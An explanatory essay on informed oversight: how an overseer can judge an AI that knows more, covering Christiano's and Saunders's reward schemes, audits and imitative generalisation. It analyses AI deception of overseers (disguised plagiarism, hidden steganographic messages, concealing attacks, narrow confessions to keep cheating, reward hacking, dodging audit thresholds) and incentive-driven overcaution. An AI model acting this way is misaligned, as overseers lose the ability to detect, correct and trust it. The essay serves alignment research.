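# Can explanations that generalise keep oversight of a more knowledgeable AI informed?

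## The problem of judging a system that knows more than you do

Informed oversight is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Developers train and supervise AI systems largely by having an overseer judge what the systems do. The overseer may be a person, another model, or a person working with a model. The overseer scores a decision during training, or approves or blocks it in use. This goes wrong when the AI relied on a fact that affects how good its decision is and the overseer doesn't know that fact. Oversight is informed when the overseer knows everything the AI knows that bears on how good the decision is.

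One proposed remedy is to have the AI give explanations that carry over to new cases, so the overseer can also judge decisions that nobody has explained. The idea comes from work by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who posed the informed oversight problem in 2016, and William Saunders, who responded with a scheme that rewards an AI for such explanations.

### Two agents and a score

Christiano's problem is a game between two agents. Agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. Agent B, the overseer, gives the pair a score, B(x, y), which is A's reward. The output also has a true value, U(x, y), which is how good it is by B's own standards. B wants A to maximise U but can reward A only through the score. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* quotes Christiano's goal that A should maximise U "to the best of A's ability". This allows A to make mistakes,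 as long as it does not knowingly choose an output that is worse by U.

The condition under which scoring achieves this comes from jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, an entry on the wiki of the forum LessWrong: B's score must be an efficient estimate of U relative to A. "Efficient" here means that A has no information that would let it predict in which direction the score errs. In symbols, for every output y that A could produce,

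E[ U(x, y) − B(x, y) | everything A knows ] = 0.

If this holds, the output that A expects to score highest is also the one it expects to have the highest true value. B can still make large mistakes, as long as A cannot predict them. If A can predict that certain outputs will score above their true value, earning reward is no longer the same task as doing good work.

The standard illustration is plagiarism. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a system that learns from human novels and has to write original ones. Even if the system is much less intelligent than a human reader by most measures, it can copy an existing novel and disguise the text with a simple rewriting scheme, so that a text search finds nothing. A reader who compared the two books would spot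 the copying, but the reader doesn't know which book to compare the new one with. In Saunders's version, the system has to write an original critical analysis using the books in a library, and the library is so large that the evaluator can look at only a small fraction of it when setting the reward.

Suppose A's best original story would get 6 out of 10 from the reader and be worth 6. A disguised copy of a forgotten classic would get 9 but be worth 0, because the reader wants original work. A has the information that the story is a copy, so it can predict that the reader will overrate it by nine points. Training on the reader's scores pushes A towards copying.

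B's greater general ability does not help much, because it does not supply the particular facts that A came across while producing this output. In one of jessicat's examples, A finds a complete solution to a Sudoku puzzle and hands over only part of it. B is better at Sudoku and can also find solutions, but most of them do not match A's squares, so B cannot tell whether A's fragment belongs to any full solution. Taylor and colleagues, crediting Christiano, make the general point that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

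In another of their examples, A draws pictures of cats, and B has to make sure that A hides no messages in the lowest-order bits of the image, which ought to be random. If A encrypts a message so that only some outside party can read it, the bits look random to everyone else, and B has to give clean and tainted pictures the same score. A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same wiki entry, points out how this differs from the Sudoku example. A can prove its Sudoku answer by showing the rest of the grid, but there is no short proof that an image is clean, only that it isn't. The difficulty is then getting evidence against an action from the agent that chose it and would lose reward by revealing that evidence.

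### When the AI knows more across the board

In Christiano's game, B is the stronger agent and is missing only a specific fact, such as that a plot was borrowed or a message was hidden. If the AI knows more than the overseer in general, the overseer could be missing a relevant fact about any output. It cannot list the outputs where this happens, and it may not understand the fact even when it comes across it. Christiano gives the example of an AI that defends a computer network. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses an interface and still learn almost nothing, because it may not understand those bits as the AI does. If the overseer rewards the appearance of safety, the AI can earn its reward either by stopping attacks or by hiding them from the overseer.

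Taylor and colleagues distinguish the informed oversight problem from scalable oversight, the problem of doing a large amount of training with limited human feedback. The informed oversight problem would remain even if feedback were plentiful, because more judgements of the disguised novel don't help if they are all uninformed.

An overseer who knows less than the AI can misjudge it both in training and in use. In training, a wrong score also changes the system, which shifts towards whatever scored well. In use, a wrong approval lets through one decision, which may be enough to cause serious harm if the stakes are high. Blocking everything the overseer does not understand is safe in a sense, but it sacrifices much of what the AI could do. Christiano gave the 80,000 Hours podcast the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an inscrutable argument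 about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up "some large space of possible things your AI could do". The same choice arises in training. If the overseer rewards only what the overseer can already follow, the AI gains nothing by using what it alone knows.

### What an explanation is, and what it is made from

An explanation here is information about a decision that the overseer receives with it and can use to judge it. For the novel, it could be a list of the books that the story draws on. Taylor and colleagues discuss such reports and point out that their form is hard to choose. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not hidden messages, and nobody knows what kind of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offence that the designers had not thought of.

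A more direct approach is to let B watch A think. According to the wiki entry, this would work in principle because B could then use all the information that A has, but B would need to understand something about how A's mind is built. With present language models, B would have two main things to watch.

One thing an overseer can read is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It is in ordinary language, so reading it takes no special tools. The model writes the text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for what follows, so the text can include steps the model actually uses to reach its answer. But it can also omit something that led the model to that answer.

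An overseer can also look at the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. They are complete in the sense that whatever affects the answer passes through them, but a person cannot read them directly. A natural-language autoencoder tries to put them into words using two models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. A successful rebuild shows that the description carried the information, but not that a human could understand it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the two models could settle on a private code in which ordinary words stand for directions in the space of activations. The rebuilding would then work perfectly, but no human could follow the text.

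### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the model's decision, and plausible if it convinces its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020, and they treated faithfulness as a matter of degree. If the plagiarising system described its novel as a meditation on nineteenth-century sea stories, the explanation would be plausible but not faithful. The overseer needs a faithful explanation, such as "Chapters one to thirty follow this book, with the names and settings changed."

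*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Faithful explanations are often most useful in these cases, because the overseer can see the bad step. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none if it leads the overseer to drop a correct suspicion. The same paper cites studies in which people often found a model's explanations of its own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

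Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and compare it with the explanation, so researchers use proxies to check faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. A proxy should at least be able to show that an explanation is unfaithful. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a 2018 finding that an explanation method isn't explaining a network if it gives the same output after researchers randomise the network's weights.

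A faithful explanation also may not give the overseer all the knowledge they lack. In its argument for the particle accelerator, the AI could explain exactly why it chose the design, and the overseer would still be unable to follow it.

### Too many decisions to explain one by one

Even a faithful and readable explanation of one decision informs the overseer only about that decision, and a deployed system makes far more decisions than anyone can study. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code, and Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development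 as of August 2026. "Leads" is defined to mean that a human supervises, corrects and approves the work, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that the human can do all of this without understanding the work.

Their evidence on what reviewers do in the laboratories consists partly of a few quotations, including an OpenAI researcher's remark that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Unlike in the accelerator example, an expert could presumably have understood most of that code by reading it, but a reviewer who approves it without reading it closely still lacks that understanding. The gap may also grow because using AI weakens people's own understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging among developers learning a new programming library.

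So the overseer needs generalising explanations, which are explanations of some cases that improve judgement or prediction on others. Researchers use the term in at least three ways.

### Prediction, teaching and coverage

*Prediction* means that the recipient can forecast what the model will do on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can do this, and describes a test in which a user sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then forecasts the output for a changed version of the input. If a lending model turns down an applicant and the explanation gives low income as the reason, the user should expect the model to accept the same applicant with a much higher income. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes prediction a criterion of faithfulness, so observers who have a faithful explanation should forecast the model's behaviour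 on nearby inputs better than observers who do not.

An explanation *teaches* when it enables the recipient to judge new cases correctly alone. For example, a diagnostic model might mark a faint line on an X-ray as a fracture and explain how to tell such lines from the shadow of a blood vessel. If a trainee then reads new X-rays more accurately without the model, the explanation has taught the trainee something about fractures, even if it revealed nothing about the model.

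*Coverage* means that the recipient can recognise other bad actions of the same class. Saunders asks for this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, where an explanation of one deceptive action should let the overseer prevent similar actions later by changing the oversight procedure or modifying the agent. For example, an overseer who learns how a copied manuscript was rewritten, and not only which book it copies, can look for traces of the same scheme in every later manuscript.

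An overseer can have one of these abilities without the others. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a case and c(x) for the correct one. An overseer who can predict the model knows f, and one who has been taught the task knows c. Someone who has worked out the lending model's income rule can predict every decision it makes without knowing whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The trainee who has learned to read X-rays will expect the model to give the correct answer, and so will mispredict it whenever it errs, unless the trainee also knows its faults. An overseer who can undo one rewriting scheme has coverage of that scheme, but may miss a copy that a different scheme produced.

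Experiments on people show that being able to predict a model's output is different from being able to correct it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model predictions. In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

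Participants who saw the formula of the two-feature model were best at predicting its prices. But they followed its advice no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected these errors less than those who could not.

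The researchers suspected information overload, and a later experiment supports that explanation. When some participants received a note that flagged the odd apartments as outliers, the difference essentially disappeared. Although the participants were laypeople, this was an easy setting for an overseer, because the model was a short formula and the key fact, the number of bathrooms, was on the screen all along. The participants overlooked information they had, but an overseer with a real knowledge gap would not have that information at all. The note that helped them was also about the apartments and added no information about the model.

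## Rewarding an AI for explanations that expose its own bad actions

If an AI copies a book and disguises the text, it has information about the copying that its overseer lacks. In a 2016 post, Christiano considered several ways to get that information from the AI. The overseer could read the AI's computation or train a separate agent to explain the AI's output. The overseer could also reward the AI for explaining itself, either through one combined reward or through separate training signals for the action and the explanation. Christiano found all of these inadequate. In 2017, Saunders proposed a repair to the combined reward.

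### Getting the information out of the agent

B could settle the plagiarism case by reading A's computation if the computation were just a list of the books A opened. But if A is a large neural network, B must understand how A's mind is built, which is the difficulty jessicat raised, and nothing in A's training makes that easier.

In Christiano's toy model, an oracle O answers every question with an unpredictable string, and an agent can learn an answer only by asking. Each query stands for a fact that the agent notices. Given an input x, agent A can cheat by choosing a string z and submitting O(zxx), the oracle's answer to z followed by two copies of x. This looks like any other random string, so the overseer B has to find z to expose it. If z is 40 bits long, B needs about 550 billion queries on average, while A needed one. Even with a million times A's query budget, B will almost always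 fail. But if A reveals z, B can confirm the cheat with a single query.

In this model, B could also catch A by reading the list of A's queries, because a query to O has only one meaning. The model therefore shows how much damage a missing fact can do, but leaves out the difficulty of interpreting A's computation.

A separate explainer, C, would have no stake in A's score and so no reason to hide A's bad actions. But C would have to find out what A knew. If C sees only the essay, it must search the library just as B would. If C also sees A's computation, it must understand that computation, which B could not do.

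The remaining option is for A to explain its own actions. Under the combined reward, A produces an action and an explanation and receives B + λ·Info. B is the overseer's score for the action, Info measures how much the overseer learns about the action from the explanation, and λ is the weight the overseer gives to information. The overseer reads the explanation before scoring, so A loses part of B when it confesses to a bad action.

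Suppose a plagiarised essay scores 0.9 if A says nothing and 0.2 if A explains where it came from, and this explanation has an Info of 1. An original essay scores 0.7 and has an Info of 0, because there is nothing to reveal. A's reward is then 0.9 for plagiarising silently, 0.2 + λ for plagiarising and confessing, and 0.7 for writing the essay itself. Silent plagiarism gets the highest reward when λ is below 0.7, and confessed plagiarism does when λ is above 0.7. Writing an original essay never gets the highest reward, whatever the value of λ, because silent plagiarism always gets more.

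Saunders describes the same dilemma in general terms. The agent drifts towards either actions that look good but go unexplained or actions that it can explain well but that aren't good. The second happens because the agent chooses both the action and the explanation. A commenter on jessicat's entry warns that if information is part of the reward, the agent will pick actions because they are "info-rich".

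The example is harsh because it gives the original essay nothing to explain. If the original's explanation had an Info of 0.5, the original would win for any λ between 0.4 and 1. But to set λ in that range, the overseer would have to know how much there is to explain about good and bad essays, which depends on facts that only A knows.

Christiano's remaining idea was to split the training signal. The part of A that chooses the action would learn only from B, and the part that writes the explanation would learn only from Info. Exposing a bad action would then lower the acting part's reward but not the explaining part's, so training would push the acting part towards actions that the explaining part cannot expose. For instance, it might choose its sources by a process that the explaining part cannot access. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues left open the question of how to train a system to produce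 both a well-rated action and an informative report.

### Scoring the action before reading the explanation

Saunders's answer, posted on 24 May 2017, makes two changes to the combined reward. First, the overseer scores the action before reading its explanation, but draws on every explanation it has already read. Second, the overseer rewards only information that it could not have worked out from what it already knew.

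The agent can now confess to a bad action without lowering that action's score. The table gives the rewards for the same essays under both schemes.

| What the agent does | Combined reward | Saunders, before the disguise is explained | Saunders, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarises silently | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Plagiarises and confesses | 0.2 + λ | 0.9 + λ | 0.2 |
| Writes an original essay | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

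The first time the agent confesses to plagiarism, it earns 0.9 + λ. That is more than it would earn by staying silent, however small λ is, so the overseer no longer has to find the right value for λ. When the agent tries the same disguise again, the overseer recognises it and gives 0.2. A second confession earns nothing because the overseer already knows about the disguise, so the agent now earns the most by writing an original essay.

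The scheme works only if explanations have coverage, because the overseer has to recognise the disguise when it is used on a different essay. Suppose there are 1,000 possible disguises and each explanation lets the overseer recognise k of them, with no overlap. The overseer will then reward about 1000/k bad essays before it can recognise every disguise. That is four bad essays if k = 250, but 1,000 if k = 1, because the overseer then learns each disguise only by rewarding a bad essay that uses it.

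The overseer does part of the generalising. Saunders suggests that after seeing one deceptive strategy, it could pay more attention to others of the same class, or search a trace of the agent's computation for signs of the strategy. Christiano's first idea failed because B had to understand A's whole computation, and looking for a known sign is much easier. In the oracle model, an overseer who has learned about O(zxx) can scan A's queries for anything that ends in two copies of x.

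Recognition does not need to be perfect either, though Saunders does not work this out. If the overseer recognises a fraction d of repeated plagiarism, a repeat earns 0.9 − 0.7d on average, which is less than the 0.7 for an original essay once d exceeds two sevenths, or about 29%. False alarms raise this threshold. If the overseer also mistakes one original essay in five for a copy and gives it 0.2, it must recognise about 43% of the copies. These averages assume that the agent cannot tell which copies will go unrecognised. If it can, it will submit only those, and a high recognition rate across all disguises will give little protection.

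### An agent that plans beyond one essay

Saunders calls it crucial that every action is a separate episode, so that the agent gains nothing by doing worse now to do better later. Confessing to a trick makes the trick less likely to work again, so an agent that cared about later essays would have a reason not to confess.

In the example, an agent can earn almost twice as much by keeping the overseer poorly informed, even while confessing every time it plagiarises. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the agent writes 1,000 essays, choosing whether each explanation exposes one disguise or 250. If it explains narrowly, it can plagiarise every time and earn 1.4 per essay, or 1,400 in total. If it explains broadly, it can plagiarise profitably only four times, and with 996 original essays its total is about 703.

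An agent that cares only about the current essay would not do this, but if any new information earns the same reward, it has no reason to explain broadly either, since it earns 1.4 in both cases. The obvious correction is to give a reward of λ for each disguise exposed, so that an explanation covering 250 of them earns 125 on top of the score. An agent that plans ahead would still do better by explaining narrowly. Over 1,000 essays, both ways of explaining would earn the same 500 for information, but the narrow way would earn about 200 more in scores. These are inferences from Saunders's set-up, and his post does not discuss how Info should grow with coverage.

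An agent may learn to connect episodes that its designer meant to be separate. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that change their own future inputs, as a content recommender does when its choices drive some users away. They built small tests for whether a system exploits this ability to improve its performance. Adding meta-learning, in which an outer process tunes how the system learns, could reveal a hidden incentive to do so. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also sometimes failed the tests. Both passed when the researchers added their mitigation strategy. Saunders's overseer creates a similar link between episodes, because each explanation changes how the overseer will score the agent's later work.

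### The price of finding new flaws

As long as some disguise remains unexplained, the agent gets the most reward by plagiarising in a new way and confessing, which earns 0.9 + λ against 0.7. In effect, the overseer is running a bug bounty in which the agent also writes the bugs. This may be worthwhile in training, where a bad essay wastes a few minutes of reading, but it is a bad idea if someone acts on the output, because the agent is then rewarded for doing harm once in every way that it can explain.

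One remedy not in Saunders's post would be to separate the score from the decision to use the output. The overseer would record a score, read the explanation, and only then decide whether to publish the essay or build the accelerator. The agent could then reveal a bad action without losing its reward, even if the overseer threw the output away. This would protect the overseer only from bad actions that come with an adequate explanation.

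The overseer also has to know that an explanation is true. An agent that writes an original essay and invents a flaw in it would earn 0.7 + λ if the overseer believed the claim, and the overseer would then misjudge later essays. A confession of plagiarism is easy to check because it names a book, but an explanation that appeals to facts beyond the overseer's understanding is harder to check. Experiments have found that explainers can mislead both people and models.

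### Tricks that come before their explanations

Saunders gives three caveats. One is that his scheme makes it much harder to train the agent to explain, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once. Neural networks usually learn a behaviour over many rewarded attempts, so by the time the agent is good at describing a disguise, the overseer may have stopped rewarding descriptions of it. The explanations may also need to be better than before to generalise.

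Even an agent with no incentive to hide anything may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy before it can explain it, since explaining may be the harder task. In the meantime, the agent is misaligned and nobody can detect it. Saunders hopes that the agent will be aligned "in the limit" if every strategy can eventually be explained. Eventual alignment offers little protection where a single undetected failure could be disastrous. Explanation may also never catch up, because an agent that keeps growing more capable may keep finding new strategies.

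Researchers can measure something close to this delay. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which Saunders co-wrote at OpenAI, compares a model's ability to recognise flaws in answers with its ability to describe them. The model produces many answers to a task, and the researchers select the best one twice, once using the model's own judgement of whether each answer has a flaw and once using the severity of the flaws that its written critiques point out. If judgement selects better answers than critiques do, the model is recognising flaws that it does not describe.

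On three simple tasks, including addition and alphabetical sorting, the gap was reversed, and critiques did better than the model's own judgement. The paper attributes this to the method, since humans checked whether each critique was valid and the model's judgement had no such help. So the result does not show that models can explain everything they recognise. The test also concerns mistakes in answers, and nobody had trained the model to get deceptive answers past an overseer.

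Saunders's last caveat is that his proposal does not help with deceptive actions that have no generalisable explanation. In the oracle model, this can happen even when the agent tells all it knows, because an explanation can teach the overseer what a bad action is without giving it a workable test for one. Suppose the overseer, B, sees only the outputs of the agent, A, and not its queries. If A reveals its z, B can confirm the cheat, but when A uses a different z next time, B again needs 550 billion queries. Even if A explains the whole strategy in one sentence and B understands it completely, B still cannot tell which outputs came from it.

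jessicat has a version of this in which the good outputs are random strings and the bad ones come from a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. There the overseer could demand that A generate its strings in a way that is provably random. That would close off the trick without any explanation, but jessicat doubts that the remedy carries over to problems that are very different from this one.

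Rewarding an AI for exposing its own bad actions cannot address harm that the AI does not know about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that informed oversight in general would not prevent accidental side effects that the AI failed to foresee.

### Severe punishment for the rare catch

Saunders also proposed a scheme, improbable oversight, that does not rely on A to explain anything. B needs a method that has some chance, however small, of catching forbidden actions. When B catches one, it gives A a penalty inversely proportional to that chance, so that any action A knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward. Saunders cites Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

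For the essay, B draws a random set of books from the library and compares the essay with them. If this exposes a copy one time in a thousand, a penalty of 900 is enough to outweigh the 0.9 that the copy earns the rest of the time. But Saunders lets B draw from all possible sets of books, and a library of only 20 books has more than a million such sets. If only the exact set of sources exposes the copy, the penalty has to be about a million times the reward. For the oracle model, B guesses a string z at random and checks whether it reproduces A's output.

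To cover deception in general, Saunders would forbid any action that some explanation would reveal to be worse than it looks. B would then draw random pieces of advice, which could be locations in A's memory or strings of text. Most of the strings would be garbage that B could ignore. But Saunders notes that the set of all possible strings would contain some strange ones, including strings that would convince B that every safe action is forbidden.

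Saunders states at the start that the scheme rests on two assumptions. The set of possible advice must always contain something that would expose the offence, and A must correctly understand how its reward works. A reinforcement learner normally learns about rewards by receiving them, and it would almost never receive this one. It would need about 81,000 plagiarised essays to estimate the average reward of plagiarism to within 0.1 in the one-in-a-thousand case, and about 81 million in the one-in-a-million case. Readers raised this objection when Saunders published the idea, and he answered that a sufficiently intelligent agent could do the calculation without ever being punished. Showing the agent made-up examples of punished plagiarism would help less, because it might learn to avoid only the methods in the examples.

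Uncertainty about which actions are forbidden distorts the incentives further. An agent that has not read the whole library may fear that its honest essay resembles a book it has never seen. In Saunders's example, the agent writes about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare could resemble one of many books by accident. The agent also gains by choosing actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. If B knew the chance of detection for each action, it could scale the penalty to match and remove both distortions. Saunders calls that assumption unrealistic and suggests using a lower bound on the chance. This would still deter actions that the agent knows to be forbidden, but would only partly reduce the excessive caution.

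In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues tested the underlying principle on small language models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from a reward model, a network used in place of human judgement. They audited a random share of outputs by using a stronger reward model's score instead, and deducted a fine if the ordinary score was too high. The share was 2%, 5% or 20%, and they adjusted the fine to keep its expected size the same. If only expected value mattered, the three audit rates should have worked equally well.

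Rare severe audits improved the model's answers less than frequent mild ones, as measured by independent judges. With frequent mild audits, the judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training in 71.4% of comparisons. With rare severe audits the figure was 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% with no audits. The rare fines still halved the share of the model's gain in score that the stronger reward model did not support. The researchers attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few heavily fined outputs dominated each training update.

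Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, came closer to Saunders's rule. One of their models, which had to write arithmetic expressions that reach a target number, had learned to cheat by changing the target. They ran a stricter check on a random 28% of the answers that passed the ordinary test, and divided the correction for each caught cheat by 0.28.

How well this worked depended on how the training method scored answers. It compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem, and often divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. One enormous penalty inflates that spread, so in a group of eight answers, the penalised one can never score below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven, including any cheats that escaped the check, each score about +0.35. In a run with this division, about 19% of answers were still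 cheats late in training. Without it, cheating fell below 1% in all three runs, but the share of new problems the model solved was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than for a model trained with a fixed penalty and the same number of checks, which were aimed at groups where few answers had passed.

In a second task, Li and colleagues checked only 10% of passing answers and tried a heavier penalty. Cheating fell to 2%, then rose to about 45% when they continued the training. So a larger penalty did not reliably make up for a low rate of checking.

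These results are evidence against using improbable oversight in ordinary reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about the case Saunders described, in which an agent understands the rule and works out the consequences, because the models in both experiments learned about the audits only through their rewards. The audit rates were also far higher than the tiny probabilities he had in mind. Wang and colleagues found a faint sign of the behaviour he worried about, agents seeking out actions that are hard to detect. When they audited every output above a known threshold of suspicion, slightly more outputs than expected fell just below it, though the difference from random audits could have been chance.

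### A small experiment that nobody seems to have run

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a small experiment that would reproduce the problem. An agent must censor data so that nobody can predict some sensitive variable from it, while keeping the data as close as possible to the original. For example, it might rewrite medical records so that they no longer reveal the patient's sex. The overseer sees a batch of censored records, with the patient's sex given for half of them, and tries to predict it for the other half. The worse the overseer's predictions are, the more reward the agent gets.

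The experimenters also give the agent the opposite goal of hiding the sensitive variable in the records, and give it its own network for recovering that variable. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that is easy for its own network to read and hard for the overseer. The agent's network also serves as an explanation, since the overseer can run it on the records and see exactly how much the agent has hidden. The agent can choose how honest to be by adding more or less random noise to the parameters of the copy it hands over.

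A commenter on the forum copy of *proposal for an implementable toy model of informed oversight* welcomed it as a more feasible form of steganography for neural networks to work out, but doubted that a copy of the agent's network would help informed oversight much without further advances in transparency. In this experiment the overseer can run the copy without understanding it, so the doubt applies mainly to settings where the overseer has to learn something from reading the network.

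Nobody appears to have published a run of this experiment or of the accumulating overseer. Saunders asked readers to point out further problems with that overseer, and his post still had no comments eight years later. The toy model could test both ideas with a small addition that he does not mention. The overseer would keep every decoding network the agent hands over and try them all on each new batch. If old networks could still decode new batches, the explanations would be generalising. The number of networks the overseer needed before the agent ran out of codes would correspond to the 1000/k in the essay example.

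## Proposals for explanations that people could apply to new questions themselves

Saunders's accumulating overseer learns from an AI's confessions about its own actions. In 2020, Christiano proposed a method that does not need them, which he called learning the prior. Researchers would search for a text about the world that helps people answer questions, and people would then apply the text to new questions themselves. If this worked, the text would teach people the subject, and they could judge new cases without relying on the AI's claims. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, wrote a simpler account of it, calling it imitative generalisation.

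### Finding a text and handing it to people

Suppose a planner has a large set D of past questions with known answers, and wants answers to a set D* of questions about the coming years. The standard method is to train a neural network on D and run it on D*. Many different rules fit D about equally well, and which one the network learns depends on details of the training method. A prior is how probable someone finds each rule before looking at the data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's complaint that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior". They may learn a rule that any person would have dismissed.

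If D were small, people could read all of it and answer a random sample of D* themselves, and a network could learn to copy them on the rest. People would then make the step from old questions to new ones, and the network would only handle questions of the kind it had practised on. But nobody can read billions of examples, so people need a digest. Christiano's method looks for the text z with the highest value of

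log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every question x in D with its known answer y. Prior(z) is how plausible people find the text on its face. P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the known answer when they assume that the text is true.

People supply both judgements and never need to consider more than one old question at a time. They cannot rate every candidate text on every question, so networks learn to predict their ratings. Researchers keep collecting ratings as the search moves to new texts.

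In Barnes's example, people label photographs of dogs by breed without knowing the breeds. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some huskies in D* are on grass. The table gives invented scores for two candidate texts.

| Text | Log prior | Fit to known photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If the bottom of the photo is mostly white, it shows a husky" | −8 | −10 | −18 |
| "A husky has a thick coat and pointed ears, like a wolf" | −3 | −12 | −15 |

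If the scores are natural logarithms, the snow text fits the known photos about seven times better, but people find it about 150 times less plausible, so the coat text is ahead overall by a factor of about 20. People who have read the coat text can recognise a husky on grass, whereas a network trained directly on D might have learned the snow rule and mislabelled the husky. Another network is then trained on people's labels for a random sample of D*. The change of background no longer affects this network, because its training photos come from the same mixture as the photos it will label.

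More photos of the same kind could reverse the coat text's lead, because the fit is a sum over examples and grows with the amount of data, while the prior stays fixed. With three times as many photos, the snow text would score −38 and the coat text −39. The prior can only decide between texts that fit the data almost equally well, as they do in Barnes's version of the example. A better text might mention that the huskies in this collection are on snow, which would fit the old photos without misleading anyone about new ones.

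Copying people on a random sample also guarantees only good average performance. Readers of Christiano's post pointed out that a network could give a disastrous answer so rarely that it never did so in training. Christiano agreed and said that other methods would have to deal with these failures. He meant his proposal to give people the knowledge to tell whether an answer is good or bad.

A reader of Barnes's post asked how imitative generalisation differs from training an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalising explanations that sound fishy. The answer was that the oracle's explanation need not match the reasoning behind its predictions. The oracle could recognise huskies by the snow but give a sensible explanation about coats and ears. Readers would approve of the explanation and the predictions on D would be correct, but the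 oracle would fail when huskies appeared on grass. In imitative generalisation, people use the text to make the predictions, so the search measures how useful the text is to them.

That argument depends on the network that stands in for people during the search. One commenter worried that this network could absorb facts about the data, making z mostly unnecessary. Christiano replied that the network is trained only to match what people would answer given z, not to match the true answers, so storing extra facts would not improve its training performance.

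### Long texts, persuasive texts and careless readers

A short text may not hold what a large network learns from billions of examples. The laws of physics might be enough to explain a record of planetary movements, but Christiano came to expect that z would generally be about as large as the network's own parameters. He originally proposed helping people read it. In amplification, a person splits a question into parts and hands them to AI assistants. In debate, two models argue about what z implies for a question, citing short passages from it, and a person judges the argument. Either method would allow z to be so long that no individual ever reads all of it.

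The assistants are neural networks too. If they learn to help on old questions and then have to help on new ones, the method again relies on a network to generalise, which people were supposed to do themselves. Christiano's answer was to always train the assistants on both sets of questions. He also grew less optimistic about having a separate model produce an enormous z piece by piece, and thought that z would have to reflect the structure of the original network.

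Barnes discusses a version in which z is a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that one neuron detects dogs' ears. People could use the network's vision without describing in words how to find an ear in a grid of pixels. But the notes could be wrong. If a note labelled a snow detector as a husky detector, people would get the same results on the old photos. Barnes hopes that they would find this network implausible, because they could see that snow sets off the husky output with no contribution from ears or tail. To notice this, they would need to understand a good deal about how the network works.

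The search could also find a text that is persuasive but false. Checking the text against the known answers can expose a false claim only if the claim affects how people would answer those questions. Suppose the coat text also said "Any dog on a beach is a terrier", and D had no photos of beaches. The sentence would not worsen the fit, so only people's sense of what is plausible could keep it out.

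A reader of Barnes's post objected that people are bad at judging how probable even simple statements are, and that nobody knows how to judge whether thousands of claims are all true together. The reply was that people would have AI help and would only need to say whether a change to the text made it more or less plausible. They could also adopt the network's prior if they came to think it was better than their own. This is a reasonable case for using the best judgement available, but it does not show that this judgement would be reliable for a text that a search had picked out of millions partly for its appeal.

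People may also make mistakes when they use a good text. Barnes notes that explaining a breed in words is probably much harder than teaching it with examples, and that people who look for listed features may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. She suggests adding diagrams. The search offers some protection, because a text that people misapply to the old photos gets a poor fit. But people may make different mistakes on new photos, which have no known answers to check against, and the final network will learn to copy those mistakes.

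Christiano also warned that finding z might be much harder than training a network on D directly. Even if z were found, people who had read a few pages of background would not forecast as well as someone who had practised on D for years. Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Experiments on parts of the method

Researchers have tested some parts of this approach. The system in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) learns concepts about numbers and sets from a handful of examples. It considers rules written in ordinary language and weighs each rule's prior probability against its fit to the examples, as Christiano's objective does. Fitting the prior to human judgements made the system generalise more like people and improved its average accuracy. So a model can learn what people find plausible,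 at least for concepts simple enough that people already understand them.

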